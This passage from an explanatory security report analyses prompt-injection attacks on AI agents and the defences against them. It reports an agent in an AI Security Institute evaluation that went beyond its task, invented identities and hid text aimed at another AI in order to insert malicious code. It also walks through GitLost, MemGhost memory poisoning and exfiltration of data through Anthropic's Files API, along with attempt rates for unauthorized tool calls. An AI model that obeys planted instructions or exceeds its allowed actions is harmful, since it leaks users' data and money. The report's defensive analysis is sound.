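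The third measure, an optional "lockdown mode", is the first that depends on who wrote the text. When an agent requests an issue in a public repository, the server checks whether the issue's author has push access, permission to change the repository's code. If not, the server returns an error. It also filters out comments by people without push access. In the demonstration, this change to the server would have been enough, because the outsider's issue would never have reached the model. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner are right, though, that GitHub can't protect an agent from text it reads elsewhere.

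Lockdown mode excludes text from untrusted authors before the model reads it, which avoids the difficult task of working out which text caused an action. GitHub can do this because it knows authors from their logins. The exclusion is a serious drawback for public projects, because an owner who wants help with bug reports from the public can't use an agent that is unable to read them. DevClass, discussing an early proposal for such a filter, called it "an interesting but crude solution" that would probably remove many useful contributions.

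Push access is also only a rough guide to who should be able to instruct the agent. A volunteer may be allowed to change the game's code but not to see the owner's private repositories. If that volunteer posts the planted issue, or innocently pastes in text from an outsider, lockdown mode lets it through.

The check later turned out to have a fault like the one Hardy described. Several people can share one copy of GitHub's server, and each may be able to see different repositories. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) explains that in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, lockdown mode set up its lookups with the first user's credentials and reused them for everyone else. The server could therefore use the wrong person's access to decide whether to trust an issue. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* warns that this could pass an outsider's text to the model as if it were safe. The flaw is rated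 6.0 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could have used it only under fairly specific conditions.

### The attacks disclosed in July 2026

Research published in July 2026 showed the same combination of powers in a newer GitHub product, Agentic Workflows. GitHub introduced it in February, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. A team writes instructions in ordinary language, and an agent carries them out when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening a new issue.

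Levi's *GitLost* describes a test that the security company Noma ran on its own repositories. The workflow started when a person or program assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private. Noma planted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. When an automatic process assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

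In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the owner had started the session and could have looked at a confirmation box. Here nobody was waiting for an answer, and the outsider's issue started the process. The agent's power to publish was also narrower, because the leak required only the ability to comment on the issue, which is close to the least an agent needs to answer people.

GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings until one worked. An action limit in ordinary software would have been harder to bypass this way. For example, if the workflow's credentials had covered only the public repository, the assistant could not have retrieved the private file, however Levi worded the request. Noma suggested that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not done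 so and had not replied to questions from The Register.

GitHub would still have refused the attacker's own request for the private file, so one technology executive quoted by InfoQ went a little too far in concluding that "the private repo was never a security boundary". The boundary failed because an agent with access to both sides of it took instructions from outside.

Constantin counted four attacks on agents, published by different teams within about ten days that month. Adversa AI lists their subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connections to other services, browser extensions and poisoned memory. Poisoned memory is the hardest of these to handle with defences that operate within a single session. The newsletter openmatter describes a tool called MemGhost, which was trained to write emails that get an agent to save a false "memory" without telling the user. In one test, it planted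 the claim that the user's daily bank transfer limit had gone up to $10,000.

MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of background runs against the popular personal agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% of runs against an agent built with Anthropic's software. A filter for poisoned email missed more than 90% of the messages. These are laboratory results, and OpenClaw's developers objected that the test left out the isolation they recommend for email.

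If such a memory gets through, the agent can act on it in a later session that doesn't contain the attacker's text. Under a rule of one repository per session, that session would count as fresh, and a check on who wrote each issue would exclude nothing. The software would have to record the source of each memory when the agent saves it, and keep that record as long as the memory lasts.

### Attempts on real targets

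Researchers carried out the GitHub leaks, the forged clicks and MemGhost. Their work shows that the attacks can succeed, and a capable attacker could presumably repeat them, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen from a real user this way. Evidence of such attacks outside research is growing, although most of it concerns attempted attacks and attack tools.

Some of it comes from text that people have placed on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes examples that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. One contained full instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another was meant to obtain secret access keys. Like the payment pages that Zscaler found, these examples show that somebody hoped an agent would obey, but they don't show that any agent did.

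In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had also reported active abuse. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises its findings, which include 22 techniques for constructing planted text and what Unit 42 considers the first observed case of someone using such text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. That case is closer to an attack on a working system, because the text targeted a reviewer's decision rather than any agent that might read it.

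Criminals also appear to think they can make money from indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found people on closed forums discussing the technique, developing tools for it and advertising them for sale. Some of the advertised methods hide instructions in calendar invitations or spread them through malicious advertising. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, gives prices from about $150 a month. A criminal's advertisement is weak evidence that a product works, but a subscription price suggests that sellers expect repeat customers. With such tools for sale, attackers may no longer need to develop the skill themselves.

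At least one attempt to compromise a real software project came from an AI agent. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026) recounts a disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. During a security evaluation, an agent went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, inventing identities to pressure the maintainer. It worked out that an AI assistant was helping to run the project, and wrote text for that assistant that was hidden from human readers. GitHub's filter for hidden text defends against that particular trick.

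Coding agents have exposed organisations' private material even when no stranger instructed them. In September, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that developers at over 300 organisations had publicly posted more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub through their agents. The developers had asked the agents to summarise their changes, attach screenshots and submit the work for review, and the agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. A rule against uploading images from internal projects to public pages would have helped, but checking who had asked for the screenshots would not have, because the request came from the developers.

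## Claude's network allowlist: an approved address and someone else's account

One way to prevent a leak like the one on GitHub is to restrict where an agent can send data, which removes the last element of the lethal trifecta. Anthropic tried this with Claude's code sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers where Claude writes and runs programs for a user. Those programs sometimes need to download software packages. By October 2025 the sandbox could connect to the internet, but the default network setting, "package managers only", limited it to a short list of approved domains.

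The first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's programming interface, or API, which lets other software use Claude. That month the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that this entry was enough for an attacker to steal a user's data. The API includes a file upload service, the Files API, which sends each file to the account whose API key comes with it. An API key is a secret string that works much like a password. Text planted in a document could lead Claude to upload the user's data with the attacker's key, which would put the data in the attacker's account.

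In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asks Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Claude also uses a new memory feature to retrieve the user's last conversation, then uploads it to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can read it. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could make several. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused it for some time before he found another version that worked.

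### What the network rule checked

Write a request from the sandbox as (d, k, x), where d is the destination, k is the key and x is the data. If L is the list of approved domains, the rule was

allow (d, k, x) if d ∈ L

An upload to the user's own account and an upload to the attacker's account have the same d, so the rule must treat them alike. The two $50 refunds posed the same problem for a rule whose only input was the action.

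Destinations are also much easier to check than keys. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a filter can usually see which site a program is contacting but can't read the request. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Code that the tool's network filter decides by the requested hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic also promises there that a hijacked agent cannot send data to servers an attacker controls. That promise could have held throughout Rehberger's attack, because the server belonged to Anthropic and the attacker controlled only an account on it.

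Nobody forged or stole a credential. The user had let Claude read the conversation, and the attacker was entitled to put files in the attacker's own account. In Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler, the client hands over a capability to the file that should receive the output. This would not have helped, because the attacker's key works in much the same way, identifying an account and granting permission to write there. But the attacker did not have permission to read the user's conversation. Gallo's rule, under which an action may use only permissions that all its causes share, would therefore have blocked the upload, provided the system had recorded the planted document as a cause.

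### Anthropic's first response

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic closed the report about an hour later as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger replied in his post that the default network settings were a security vulnerability: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." By 30 October Anthropic had told him that leaks of this kind were in scope and that it had closed the report because of a process error. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* confirms that Anthropic reversed its decision after he published the post.

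The classification affects who has to fix what. If the model is at fault, Anthropic should train Claude to resist planted instructions and can leave the network rule alone. If the rule is at fault, engineers can fix it in ordinary software without waiting for a model that never follows planted instructions. Both contributed here, but only the rule could be fixed completely.

Anthropic's documentation had already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information from a conversation to malicious third parties, and it advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But as Rehberger pointed out, a user who saw that network access covered "package managers only" could reasonably have concluded that the setting prevented such leaks. Monitoring is also difficult when the suspicious step is a connection to Anthropic itself.

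### The same weakness in Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that can use files in a folder the user selects. Two days later the security company PromptArmor reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the same attack worked on Cowork. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer kept separate from the user's real one. The VM blocked connections to almost every domain but allowed connections to Anthropic's API.

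PromptArmor tested Claude Haiku with a folder of confidential property documents and a file containing hidden instructions. Claude uploaded a loan estimate, including financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account without needing a person's approval. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting planted text, leaked customer records through the same route.

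According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed the flaw. The stakes were higher by then because Cowork gave Claude access to files on the user's computer, and Anthropic meant it for people without technical training. Anthropic advised these users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program.

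Two days after PromptArmor's report became public, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to change Cowork's VM and how it interacted with the API. Anthropic later described the repair in *How we contain Claude across products*, crediting an unnamed third party with the discovery. Willison (2026), however, linked to the article on 30 May and identified the case as the Files API leak.

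### Adding an account to the rule

Rehberger had proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The rule then becomes

allow (d, k, x) if d ∈ L and, where d is Anthropic's API, k belongs to the user's session

To fix this in Cowork, Anthropic routes traffic from the VM to the API through a proxy, a program that can inspect each request and refuse it. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that VM for that session. It refuses a request with an attacker's key, even though the destination is still on the allowlist.

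Shortening the list could not have stopped the attack without breaking Cowork. The product depends on Anthropic's API, and the attack works as long as that API is on the list, however many other domains Anthropic removes. Approving only some of the API's functions wouldn't help where the legitimate work and the theft use the same function.

The original sandbox is a less clear case. Anthropic's API is not a package manager, and if nothing in the sandbox needed it, Anthropic could have closed this leak by taking the API off the allowlist, without checking accounts.

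Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because the information about the session is available there. Anthropic's servers already verify every key, and in the attack they correctly found that the key belonged to a registered customer. But they could not tell that the request came from somebody else's Cowork session, because such a request looks the same as one from any other program that uses the API.

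Code that gained full control of the VM might be able to interfere with this check, because the check runs inside the VM. Anthropic also observes that the standard isolation tools in its products held up, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. The fix is another proxy that Anthropic wrote itself, so some of the same caution applies.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a related check that companies can apply to their own networks. A company's proxy adds a list of approved organisations to each request for Claude, and Anthropic refuses the request if the account belongs to any other organisation, even if the API key is valid. This division of work is sensible because the company can tell which requests come from its network, while Anthropic can tell whose key each request carries.

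On a company computer, this would probably have blocked PromptArmor's upload, because the traffic left through the company's network. It would not have blocked the upload in Rehberger's demonstration, which started on Anthropic's servers. It also doesn't distinguish between accounts within one organisation, so a dishonest colleague's key would still be accepted. The proxy has to decrypt employees' traffic to Claude, which some companies may not want.

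Neither check covers the other services on an allowlist. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other approved domains allowed similar attacks. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) makes the general point that any service that accepts uploads from account holders can leak data "if the attacker can supply the credentials". To extend Rehberger's remedy, an operator would have to know which accounts on each service belong to the user and inspect every request to find which account it uses. If the user has no account on a service, it would be simpler to allow downloads and refuse uploads, provided the service separates the two.

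### A list that was wrong about the action

Rehberger had found a different kind of mistake a few months earlier in Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands. To interrupt developers less often, Anthropic had exempted some commands it considered harmless. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that a few of these could send information to an outside server. Text planted in a file that Claude Code was examining could therefore get it to read secrets, such as a developer's API keys, and send them away without confirmation.

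Rehberger reported this on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-55284, with a severity of 7.1 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which is accurate, because whoever compiled the list had wrongly judged these commands harmless.

Rehberger's proposed remedy was to take the commands off the list, so that Claude Code would ask before using them. No information about accounts was necessary. The developer was logged in correctly, the commands ran on the developer's machine, and confirming either fact would not have made the commands harmless. (A rule that also examined the argument values might have let some uses through without asking, a kind of check that matters even more when agents make payments.)

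The two allowlists misled their users in different ways:

| | Claude Code's commands | Claude's domains |
|---|---|---|
| **What the entry approved** | Commands that seemed harmless | Connections to Anthropic's API |
| **What was wrong** | The commands could send data out | The rule ignored whose account received the data |
| **Effect of removing the entry** | A few more questions for the developer | Cowork stops working |
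| **What the rule needed** | A correct judgement of the commands | The account as well as the address |

An allowlist entry can permit more than its author thought, as the commands did. The author can discover this by studying what the entry alone makes possible. Rehberger did roughly that for the commands, with some help from Claude, which picked out the risky ones when he gave it the list. Studying the API entry would also have revealed that the API accepts uploads, but that is part of its purpose. An upload there is theft only when the account belongs to someone other than the user, and no description of the address shows whose account is being used.

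Anthropic itself attributes the Cowork leak more to overlooked functions. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now prefers to call each entry a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything a program can do there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) draws the same lesson. The lesson is sound and would have led a careful reviewer to notice the Files API. But on its own it suggests approving fewer functions, whereas Anthropic's fix kept the API on the list and restricted the account. Anthropic probably made both mistakes at first: it had not considered uploads to strangers' accounts, and once it did, it still needed a rule that could recognise them.

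An operator who confuses the two mistakes would choose the wrong fix. Shortening the allowlist after a Files API leak will remove useful services and may leave the one that leaks. If the problem was an unsafe command, checking logins more carefully won't help, because everyone involved was who they claimed to be.

Removing a command from the list also has limits, because the developer must then decide whether to approve it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through, but it suggests that approval is a weak barrier. Anthropic later added a sandbox to Claude Code that blocks network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. With that block in place, a hijacked command cannot send data out, even if someone once judged the command harmless.

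### What planted text can still do

Cowork checks the account that a request uses, but that account may not belong to whoever caused the request. In Rehberger's attack, the same person wrote the planted text and owned the receiving account, so checking the account was enough to stop the theft. Planted text can still reach Claude and might lead it to alter files in the user's folder or give the user a false summary, within the user's own session and with the correct token.

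Such hijackings have become rarer. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark of planted instructions succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

Data may also leave by routes that the network list doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, which describes the product as of October 2026, the network settings do not apply to web search, the tool for fetching web pages or tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The page-fetching tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, but a connected email tool could send a file to anyone its own rules allow. Anthropic describes the chance of a successful attack as "non-zero" and advises people not to give Cowork access to financial documents and similar files.

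Since the repair, most new Cowork sessions have moved to temporary environments on Anthropic's servers, and Claude reaches the user's folders through a desktop app. Anthropic's safety page explains how these environments are isolated from one another and from the user's network, but not how they check accounts. The containment article describes the session-token proxy only for Cowork, so it does not show whether the original chat sandbox received the same repair. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation for that sandbox, *Create and edit files with Claude*, still included the warning about leaks. It recommended switching off network access as the most secure choice, but noted that tools connected through the Model Context Protocol could still communicate.

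In February 2026, Anthropic staged an attack on itself that neither account checks nor tracing planted text would have caught. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the genuine user, in the user's own session, and Anthropic comments that a human contractor would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the files and network connections available to Claude would have stopped the attack. A simple list of approved domains would have been enough here, because the outside server would not have been on it.

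## Payment agents: an audit of what common frameworks check before a tool runs

Anthropic repaired Cowork's network rule by checking the account in each request as well as the address. Agents that handle money need a similar check, because the same payment tool can make an ordinary payment or empty a business's account, depending on the account number and the sum in the call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common agent frameworks make that check. As of June 2026, they did so only if a developer added the check.

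Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call, with its particular values, may run. For example, capability gating determines whether the support assistant has a refund tool, while per-call authorization determines whether it may now refund $50 on order 4417.

"Capability" here means a tool on the agent's list, not an unforgeable reference of the kind that would have protected Tymshare's billing file. Listing a tool does not grant permission to use any particular account. That permission comes from a payment key that the software attaches to every call, an arrangement closer to ambient authority.

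### What the three frameworks check

The audit covers three general toolkits for building agents (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read their public source code at fixed versions, so that others can examine the same lines, and checked whether any software in each compares the model's values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if they don't match. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and does not claim to have found a vulnerability that belongs in the public catalogue.

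LangChain takes the tool's name from the model's output, looks it up, usually checks that the input values have the right form, and runs the tool. The form check can reject a word where the tool needs a number, but it accepts a thief's account number if the number is correctly written. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run when certain events occur, but a callback's result does not reliably stop the call. LangGraph works in much the same way.

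LlamaIndex checks that a tool with the requested name exists, then passes it the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an ordinary "not found" result to the model and raises no security warning. A person can approve a call only if the tool's author has written an approval step.

Stripe's toolkit has stronger limits. A developer can choose which actions it offers and use a restricted key to block whole types of operation. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks.

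To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant with LangChain tools for issuing refunds and changing the payout account, which receives the merchant's takings. In place of a hijacked model's output, the test used a fixed request to change the payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal process made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. The tests confirm the reading of the code, but they don't show how many working agents are exposed, because a developer may have put a check inside the tool itself.

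### Who should add the check

The makers of these frameworks could fairly object that they never promised to check the values. In its *Security policy*, LangChain asks developers to limit permissions and to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way those permissions allow. LangChain had already said in 2024 that developers "are responsible for the security of their tools". Microsoft calls security in its agent framework a shared responsibility and leaves developers to validate inputs and configure tools.

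This arrangement is reasonable because a framework's maker can't know which bank accounts a merchant owns or how large a refund the merchant allows. But limiting permissions doesn't close the gap for an agent that issues refunds, because the agent needs a key that permits refunds, and the key doesn't specify which ones. A framework could still refuse every payment until the developer supplied some permitted values. Some developers would probably permit everything to get their agent working, but they would at least have made a decision.

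Other companies have recognised the problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says it is a common mistake to rely on an agent's own judgement without an independent check at the tool. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in point for checking a call against a policy, and introduces an open-source toolkit that adds one.

LangChain lets developers add checks before a tool runs. LangChain's *Custom middleware* explains how to wrap code around each tool call, including code that stops the call. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a ready-made approval step. By November 2026, this step could depend on the values in the call, so a developer could require approval only for refunds above $20, for example. The developer has to list the tools that need review, and any tool not on the list runs without it. LangChain also checks the developer's condition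 again after the reviewer answers. If the call no longer meets the condition for review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call.

Stripe has gone further on its remote server. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, as of November 2026, when an agent uses a person's login, Stripe can require that person to confirm refunds and money transfers on its own website. This is better than ServiceNow's confirmation, which an impostor could give in the same conversation. For agents with their own keys, Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes default approval rules for refunds, cancelled subscriptions and outgoing payments that prevent users from approving their own requests.

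Stripe marks sending money to a new recipient as needing confirmation, but it doesn't mark setting up the recipient that way. The person who approves the transfer therefore has to notice if the recipient is wrong.

### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

The missing check matters only if models make unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports results from a companion benchmark of 27 models, which counts an attempt when a model issues an unauthorized tool call or reproduces a secret marker from the test data. The test software blocks any real effect, so the figures are rates of attempts rather than thefts.

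On average, 12 low-cost models made an attempt in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group. GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made an attempt in every trial. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some others had high rates.

Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, but the uncertainty has a rough limit because every model's rate must lie between 0 and 1. If the rates varied as widely as the two averages allow, and the models were a random sample, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 to almost 80 percentage points. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The models aren't a random sample, though, since some makers have models in both groups.

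Mellafe Zuvic calls the low-cost group "deployment-tier" because companies have an incentive to use cheap models for high-volume work. The label is inferred from price, and the benchmark has no data on which models companies use for payments.

The wording of the planted text also made a large difference. When it presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task rather than as a crude demand, Mistral Large's attempt rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%, and Gemma 3 12B's rose from zero to 57.1%. A model with a low average can still have a serious weakness. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted the forbidden action in only 4% of the benchmark's Spanish trials with this wording, but it tried to make the unauthorized payout in all ten trials of a separate Spanish payment scenario.

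*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, provides similar evidence on how such attacks work. Across 19 models, a language model judged the attack successful in 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a prerequisite for its task, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who gets the requested work has little reason to check what else the agent did.

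### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a check called ScopeGate, which is ordinary software between the model and its tools. The operator writes its policy in advance, and nothing in the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, planted text that changed a call could also change the list of permitted values. ScopeGate takes each call through five stages:

1. **Scope:** the policy must list the tool, so an unknown or misspelled name fails.
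2. **Permitted values:** if the policy lists values for an argument, such as an account or customer, the call must use one of them.
3. **Money ceiling:** the amount of a payment or refund must be an ordinary number from zero up to the ceiling.
4. **Protection against repeats:** where the policy requires one, trusted software must have supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
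5. **Default refusal:** the call runs only if it has passed every other stage, and any error counts as a refusal.

Suppose the merchant's policy lists the tool for changing the payout account, with the merchant's own account as the only permitted value. A hijacked model then calls the tool with the attacker's account. The call passes the scope stage because the tool is listed, but it fails the next stage because the account isn't permitted, so ScopeGate refuses it before the tool runs. In the test with the simulated merchant, ScopeGate refused the same call that LangChain's normal process had carried out.

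The refusal doesn't depend on why the model made the call. The account would not be on the list whether the attacker had planted text or sabotaged the model during training.

Mellafe Zuvic ran 48 fixed tests with disguised names, values of the wrong type, strange amounts and missing keys, and ScopeGate let none through. The tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted NaN, the special value for "not a number". That version refused amounts above the ceiling, but NaN never counts as greater than any number. The current version requires the amount to be within the permitted range, so it refuses NaN.

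In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls.

The refusals mostly follow from the design, since an account is either on the list or not. The tests can find programming mistakes, as happened with the special value, but Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the software and the tests, and the merchant was simulated. The evidence on harmless calls is much weaker because only ten were tested. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in eighteen. Ten calls also can't show how often a real business would need to pay someone not yet on its list.

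### An approved refund that nobody wanted

Suppose the support assistant now has a ScopeGate policy that lists the refund tool and all current orders, with a ceiling of $50. A planted ticket leads the assistant to request a $50 refund on order 4417. ScopeGate allows the call because the tool and the order are listed, the amount is within the ceiling, and the software supplies an idempotency key as it would for any refund. Yet no customer or member of staff asked for the refund. An attacker who had placed an order could get money back this way without changing any account number.

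Mellafe Zuvic's definition of per-call authorization includes the principal and the session as well as the values. ScopeGate receives trusted context, but the published algorithm uses it only to look for the idempotency key. With a fixed policy and a key present, its decision depends only on the tool and the values, so it must treat Ana's honest refund and the planted one alike. ScopeGate limits actions much more finely than a tool menu does, but it doesn't identify who initiated them.

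The ceiling, like the shop's original cap, doesn't limit the number of refunds, and an idempotency key only prevents the same refund from being repeated. *Authorization Architectures* identifies limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Enforcing a limit on the daily total would require a record of earlier calls, which ScopeGate's five stages don't use.

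### When narrow values are enough

It matters less who caused a tool call when the permitted values leave an attacker little to gain. If the policy permits only one payout account, a hijacked agent can only set the account to what it already is, so the merchant doesn't need to know who caused that call. The restriction also causes little inconvenience, because businesses rarely change banks, and a member of staff can update the policy when they do.

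Other actions are harder to narrow:

| Action | A narrow rule | What planted text could still cause | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change the payout account** | Only the merchant's own account | Nothing useful to an attacker | Staff must update the policy after a change of bank |
| **Refund an order** | Only returned items, once each, up to the price paid | A refund that the shop already owes | Ana must send back the broken lamp first |
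| **Pay a supplier** | Only known suppliers, up to a ceiling | Payment of a known supplier's unapproved invoice | New suppliers wait for staff |
| **Email a customer** | Only the address on the order | A false message, or another customer's data | The agent can't write to anyone else |

The refund rule works well because it depends on whether the shop owes the money. If the warehouse has recorded the return, the worst a planted request can do is make the shop pay the refund early.

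The rule requires the shop to keep reliable records that an attacker can't edit through a ticket. It also makes the assistant less flexible. Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay fixed during a conversation, so a return that the warehouse records while Ana is chatting wouldn't count until her next conversation.

The shop could instead give each customer's session its own policy. When Ana logs in, her policy would list only her orders, so text planted in her session could not trigger refunds on anyone else's. This helps least in the session of a staff member who handles refunds for many customers, because that session needs access to many orders and is where the planted ticket arrives.

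Supplier payments and emails leave more room for harm even when the allowed values are narrow, so the operator still needs evidence that an authorized person wanted the particular payment or message.

### Checking calls against what the user approved

Mellafe Zuvic cites earlier work on per-call authorization and doesn't claim to have invented it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) checks each call against permissions the user has approved. Before acting, the agent submits a plan, and software works out the smallest set of OAuth permissions that covers it. If the user hasn't granted them all, the software prompts the user for the rest. It then blocks any call outside the approved set.

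The choice of permissions is an optimisation problem. For each available permission v, let x_v be 1 if the software selects it and 0 if not. The software minimises

Σ_v cost(v) · x_v

while making sure that the selected permissions cover every call in the plan. Zhu and colleagues base the cost on how many operations a permission allows, so the software avoids broad permissions when narrower ones will do. They found six cases in which ChatGPT's or Claude's connections to other services requested more than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes, Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best set.

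In one example, a user asks the agent to answer an email and grants it permission to read the inbox. The email contains a planted request to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the software has to request full access to the account, and the user can notice the change and refuse.

But MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from calling a different tool in the same permission group, or the same tool with different values. If a user had approved a permission that covered changes to payout accounts, MiniScope would allow the change to the attacker's account, because it checks every call but doesn't authorize the values. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because more detailed questions might lead users to approve everything without reading. Even with grouped permissions, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation in their simulations of three months of Gmail use,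 depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

ScopeGate avoids those questions by having the operator choose the values in advance. This suits a merchant with one bank account better than a person who pays different people every week. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead take the permitted values from the user's request. They point out that a $500 limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. They call a general limit like this access control, a term that also covers ScopeGate, and use "authorization" for what a user has delegated for one task.

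Their system, PAuth, sends the user's signed task to each service involved. A language model at each service translates the task into the calls it implies, and ordinary software compares the agent's actual calls with them. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but refuses $101 or a different recipient.

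In the shop, a request to summarise tickets implies no refunds, so PAuth would refuse the planted $50 refund that ScopeGate allows. PAuth comes closer to authenticating the initiator, because each call must follow from the user's request. It still depends on the user reading each task carefully before submitting it, and on the service's model translating the task correctly. A mistranslation would usually lead to an unnecessary question, since the software refuses any call the translated task doesn't imply.

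Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, all of which it blocked. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without further questions to the user. The other 29 left out details or told the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, and all of them ran once the researchers had rewritten them. For example, one request to update a rent payment had to be rewritten to include the new amount, which the user may have wanted the agent to find.

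A staff member who asks the assistant to settle the open refund tickets would face the same problem. Either PAuth would have to prompt them about refunds whose details appear only in the tickets, or they would have to list the orders and amounts first, which is much of the work they wanted to hand over.

A user can also let outside data decide part of a task. In one of the shopping tests, the user asks for the cheapest item under $80, and PAuth checks that the agent picked it from the shop's signed product list. The signature proves that the list came from the shop, but on a marketplace where anyone can sell goods, a dishonest seller could still get the sale by offering a worthless item at the lowest price.

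## CaMeL: permissions that depend on where data came from

ScopeGate and PAuth both rely on ordinary software outside the model to check the model's requests. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body that advises on computer security, recommended such safeguards. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why the model can't be its own safeguard. SQL injection can be fixed by keeping commands separate from data, but prompt injection can't be fixed that way, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, without distinguishing instructions from data.

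David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but training and filtering only make a model harder to confuse. Designers should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use its tools, and restrict those tools with fixed rules. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the job may not suit a language model.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

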